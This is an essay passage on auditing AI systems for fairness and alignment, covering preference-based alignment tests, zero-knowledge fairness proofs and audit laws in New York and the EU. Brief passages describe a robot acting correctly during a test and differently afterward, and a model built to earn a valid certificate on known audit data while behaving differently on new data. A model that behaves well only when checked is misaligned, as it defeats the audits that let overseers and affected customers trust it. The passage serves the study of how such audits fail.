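Watching what the robot does can't replace the third assumption. Brown and colleagues show that exact alignment is impossible to prove from actions alone, because a robot that is indifferent between two routes may take the right one during the test and the wrong one the next day.

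In a driving simulator where a program stood in for the human, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them used only six questions. In a small pilot, a test based on real people's preferences was right 72% of the time.

A test of this kind would check the savings assistant for partiality. The tester would list the factors that might influence its choices, such as the customer's balance at 65, her risk and the bank's income, and ask it to choose between plans that trade one against another. The assistant would fail if it gave up some of the customer's balance to raise the bank's income. But the proof wouldn't apply if its choices also depended on something missing from the list, such as keeping her in the app. And no one knows how to write a chatbot's aims as a short list of weights, or whether it has stable aims at all.

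### Proofs about a secret model

Zero-knowledge proofs offer another way to audit a model that a company wants to keep secret. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The company first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the model without revealing it. The company then proves that this model meets a stated fairness measure, and the auditor can verify the proof without seeing the model.

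The obvious way to certify that a model is fair is to run it on a set of cases and prove that the gap between groups is small. *ZK-SR117* (2026) reports a demonstration on 32,768 real American mortgage applications from 2022, in which the proven difference in approval rates was within 0.29 percentage points of the true value for held-out data. Such a proof shows that the calculation is correct, but not that the data make sense. The researchers found that a placeholder code in the records had been distorting the fairness statistic, and they had to correct it with a published cleaning rule.

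*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calculates an upper limit on the gap in selection rates from the model's internal weights and two facts about the population, without using individual cases. The two facts, which a census office might publish, are how much the groups' averages differ on each characteristic and how far individuals can be from their group's average. The system took 343 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 47 million parameters, which is large for this kind of proof but tiny next to a modern chatbot. The limit can be well above the actual gap, and it holds only if real applicants match the published figures.

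These proofs work well against a company that swaps models, provided that each customer also receives proof that her answer came from the certified model. *OATH* (2024) extends the guarantee in this direction by checking a sample of the answers a system has given in use. Even with these proofs, somebody has to choose the fairness measure, and the audit needs fresh cases. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a company that knows the audit data in advance can build a model that earns a valid certificate and then behaves quite differently on new data.

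Neither kind of proof establishes anything about a person's later life. A fairness proof covers a calculation on a model and some data, but a customer's life at 65 also depends on share prices, her health and what she does with the advice. The test by Brown and colleagues concerns the customer's interests, but it takes her reward function as given. Bob and Diana's cases are hard because people disagree about which of their judgements should serve as the reward function. The assumption of rationality also means that the robot always works out the best action, which rules out by definition an assistant that has the right goals but misjudges the next thirty years.

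A developer might be able to prove a narrower claim about partiality, such as that a simple savings program never recommends the more expensive of two funds that track the same index. Such a program would have kept the customer in the bank's fund from losing $10,200, and the proof would not require predicting anything about her retirement.

### Audits required by law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires audits for group bias. Employers that use automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. They must also publish a summary and notify the candidates. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids publishing comparisons that are mostly noise, but the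 smallest groups may go unaudited.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and they found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with an embarrassing audit result can therefore conclude that the law doesn't apply, and an outsider can't easily show otherwise, so the published reports are probably not typical of the tools in use.

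The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department relied mainly on complaints, but three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about these tools never reached the department. Even with a working helpline, complaints would be a weak source of evidence, because a rejected candidate sees only her own rejection and can't compare selection rates.

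The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closer to the claim about long-run interest. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they create, including discrimination and harm to users' mental and physical well-being. Each platform pays an independent auditor to check every year whether it has met its obligations. The auditor checks whether the platform assessed its risks and took reasonable steps to reduce them, so a clean report doesn't mean that users are better off or that the feed treats groups alike. The Act addresses partiality only indirectly, by requiring platforms to label advertisements and disclose the main factors behind their recommendations.

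The Act's rules on data access may be more useful than its audits. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from these platforms to study such risks. Results from long-term holdouts would be especially useful for judging users' long-run interest, but researchers would still depend on the platform to supply them. The 2026 paper on hidden audits lists earlier cases in which Facebook changed its algorithm during a study without notice, and in which companies shared data with errors serious enough to undermine published research. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

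The EU's AI Act concentrates on group bias in its duties for "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring and credit scoring. Developers will have to examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, test their systems' accuracy and keep records. In most of these fields, developers check their own compliance, with no outside auditor. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

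The Act also provides for a right to an explanation. Ajarra and Basu give the example of a bank's algorithm refusing someone a loan. An explanation may help her contest the refusal, but it won't show her how often the bank refuses people like her. Investment advice isn't on the high-risk list, so the savings assistant would fall outside these duties. If it steered her towards the bank's own fund, she would have to rely on the existing rules for financial advisers.
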